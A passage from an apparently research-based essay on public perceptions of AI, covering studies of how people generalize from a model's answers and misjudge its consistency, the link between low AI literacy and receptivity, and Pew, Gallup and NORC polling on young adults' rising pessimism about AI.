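The student ends up with 50 correct answers, fewer than without the AI. Dividing the work the opposite way would have produced 75. Watching the AI work might not correct the mistake, because in the experiments it persisted even after participants had seen many of ChatGPT's results.

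The same assumption leads people to infer too much from a single failure. A person who can't count the letters in a word almost certainly can't do advanced maths. But AI can miscount the r's in "strawberry" and still solve some of the world's hardest maths problems, as MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* points out. Someone who has seen AI miscount letters may never try it on the problems it can solve.

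Dreyfuss and Raux also studied an AI that answered parents' questions about childcare. About 95% of its answers were helpful, but potential users reacted differently to its errors depending on whether a person might make them. An odd mistake may put a parent off more than an ordinary one that is just as unhelpful.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from one of a language model's answers to another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimates for the other question, so the researchers looked for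 pairs where it did. When people did generalize, they followed patterns regular enough for a computer to predict.

These patterns can make a more capable model do worse in use. In a hypothetical example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic, but trusts the second with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gets 100 right, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model. When Vafa and colleagues tested real models on the questions people were predicted to give them, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse where mistakes were very harmful.

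Two other experiments suggest that people see AI as more consistent, and more like themselves, than it is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of what GPT-4o would choose for a human user were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

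Participants in the 2023 experiment also overestimated AI relative to themselves. Gallup's respondents may instead have been comparing AI with a doctor or a financial adviser, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. A person could reasonably think that AI is better at medicine than they are but worse than their doctor.

How hard a task is for humans can't fully explain how people rated AI in Gallup's polling. Most adults find driving easy, yet it is one of the tasks they most often say AI does worse than humans. The danger may matter more, since 83% told Gallup in 2024 that they were concerned about AI driving vehicles.

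### Chatbots, films and advertising

Many people worried about AI before they had used a chatbot. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 33% had ever used a chatbot, so at least 18% were concerned without having used one. Their worries probably came from the news, films and other people, though some may have encountered AI in other products. Concern rose most, from 38% to 52%, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

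By February 2026 about half of adults used chatbots, but most didn't use the models that did best in the tests of professional work and research. In a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 44% had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 6% Claude. It is also hard to tell from a product's name how good the model was. Someone who last tried ChatGPT in 2023 used a far weaker model than someone who tried it in 2026, and both may answer a pollster from memory.

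Films may have given people a picture of AI long before they could use it. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of people who explained their views on AI's risks mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The killer machines in both films are highly capable, so the films could make people more afraid of AI without making them doubt its abilities. But people may name a famous film because it illustrates a fear they already have.

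Only a minority of the public thinks AI is overhyped. Yam said that 36% thought people described AI's importance about right and another 36% thought they made too little of it, which leaves at most 28% who thought they made too much of it. Many more people distrust the companies. In 2024, 59% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who understood AI less were usually more open to using it. People surveyed expected the opposite. The pattern appeared in data from several countries and in six further studies. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the studies of individuals, because countries also differ in wealth, age and much else.

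People who knew less about AI were more open to it because they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was did not explain their openness. The gap in openness was smaller for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities. Openness to AI is therefore poor evidence of how capable a person thinks it is.

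This gives companies a reason not to explain their products too well. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from marketing to people who know less about AI and from keeping some of the technology's seeming magic. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that stressing this magic may also lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

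The AI experts in Pew's survey knew the most about AI and were the most enthusiastic, which seems to contradict Tully's finding. But people who find AI exciting are more likely to make a career of it, and Tully and colleagues were comparing ordinary consumers. Gallup's results fit Tully's better. The share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and opinion has become more negative since 2025. However, people who call themselves knowledgeable may not be, and many other things changed in those two years.

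### Use without trust

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would not allow AI any role. Some may doubt that AI would decide well, and others may want a person to decide even if it would, as in the Harvard survey of occupations.

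Some fears assume that AI will be very capable. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 64% of Americans agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% said it will help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. Respondents had to pick one of the two statements, so the result probably overstates how settled their views are. People who fear this kind of harm have no reason to feel reassured when AI does better on a test.

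Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but few mention jobs when they describe AI's dangers in their own words. In a survey Yam discussed, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Of these, 27% mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, 17% mentioned losing control of AI, and 9% mentioned jobs.

### Young adults' change of mind

Adults under 30 use AI more than any other age group. In November 2025, 73% used it in their personal lives and 58% at work, at least occasionally, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Yet the share of them who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest of any age group, and chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, even if Gallup interviewed only 300 people under 30 each year.

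In 2023, 30% of young adults saw more harm than good in AI, compared with 40% of all American adults. Young adults are now more negative than the average. If they make up about a fifth of adults, the share of other adults who saw more harm than good fell from roughly 43% to 37% over the same three years. The national average hardly moved because this fall offset the rise among young adults.

Older adults are also more likely to be unsure how AI will affect society, which makes the age gap in pessimism look wider. In February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 35% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026). But 21% of the older group weren't sure, compared with 8% of the younger group. Among people who gave a clearly positive or negative answer, 77% of the younger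 group and 70% of the older group were negative.

Young adults have become more worried about AI's effect on jobs. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share who expect it to create more fell from 14% to 5%. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), Marco Marabelli, a professor there, says that students and young professionals fear companies will use AI instead of people.

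But expecting job losses can't by itself explain why young people are more negative than others, because 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expect them too. The losses may matter more to someone who has yet to start a career. Marabelli also thinks young people care more about the electricity and water that data centres use. Pew's October 2026 survey supports this. It found that young adults are driving a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

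Disappointment with the quality of AI's work is a less convincing explanation, because young adults who had found AI useless would have had less reason to raise their estimate of how many jobs it will take. They may still think employers will use it anyway.

People who use AI can also find things they dislike about it, even when it works. Of the language model users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on it, and 39% sometimes felt they were cheating. Many also said it had helped them learn or do better work. These figures cover users of all ages, but students may be especially likely to feel they are cheating. If most of a class uses a chatbot, a student who refuses may get worse marks, so a student could use one every day and still wish that nobody had it.

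Polls like these can't show that using AI caused the change. Gallup and NORC questioned different people, and the young adults who turned against AI may not be the ones who use it most.
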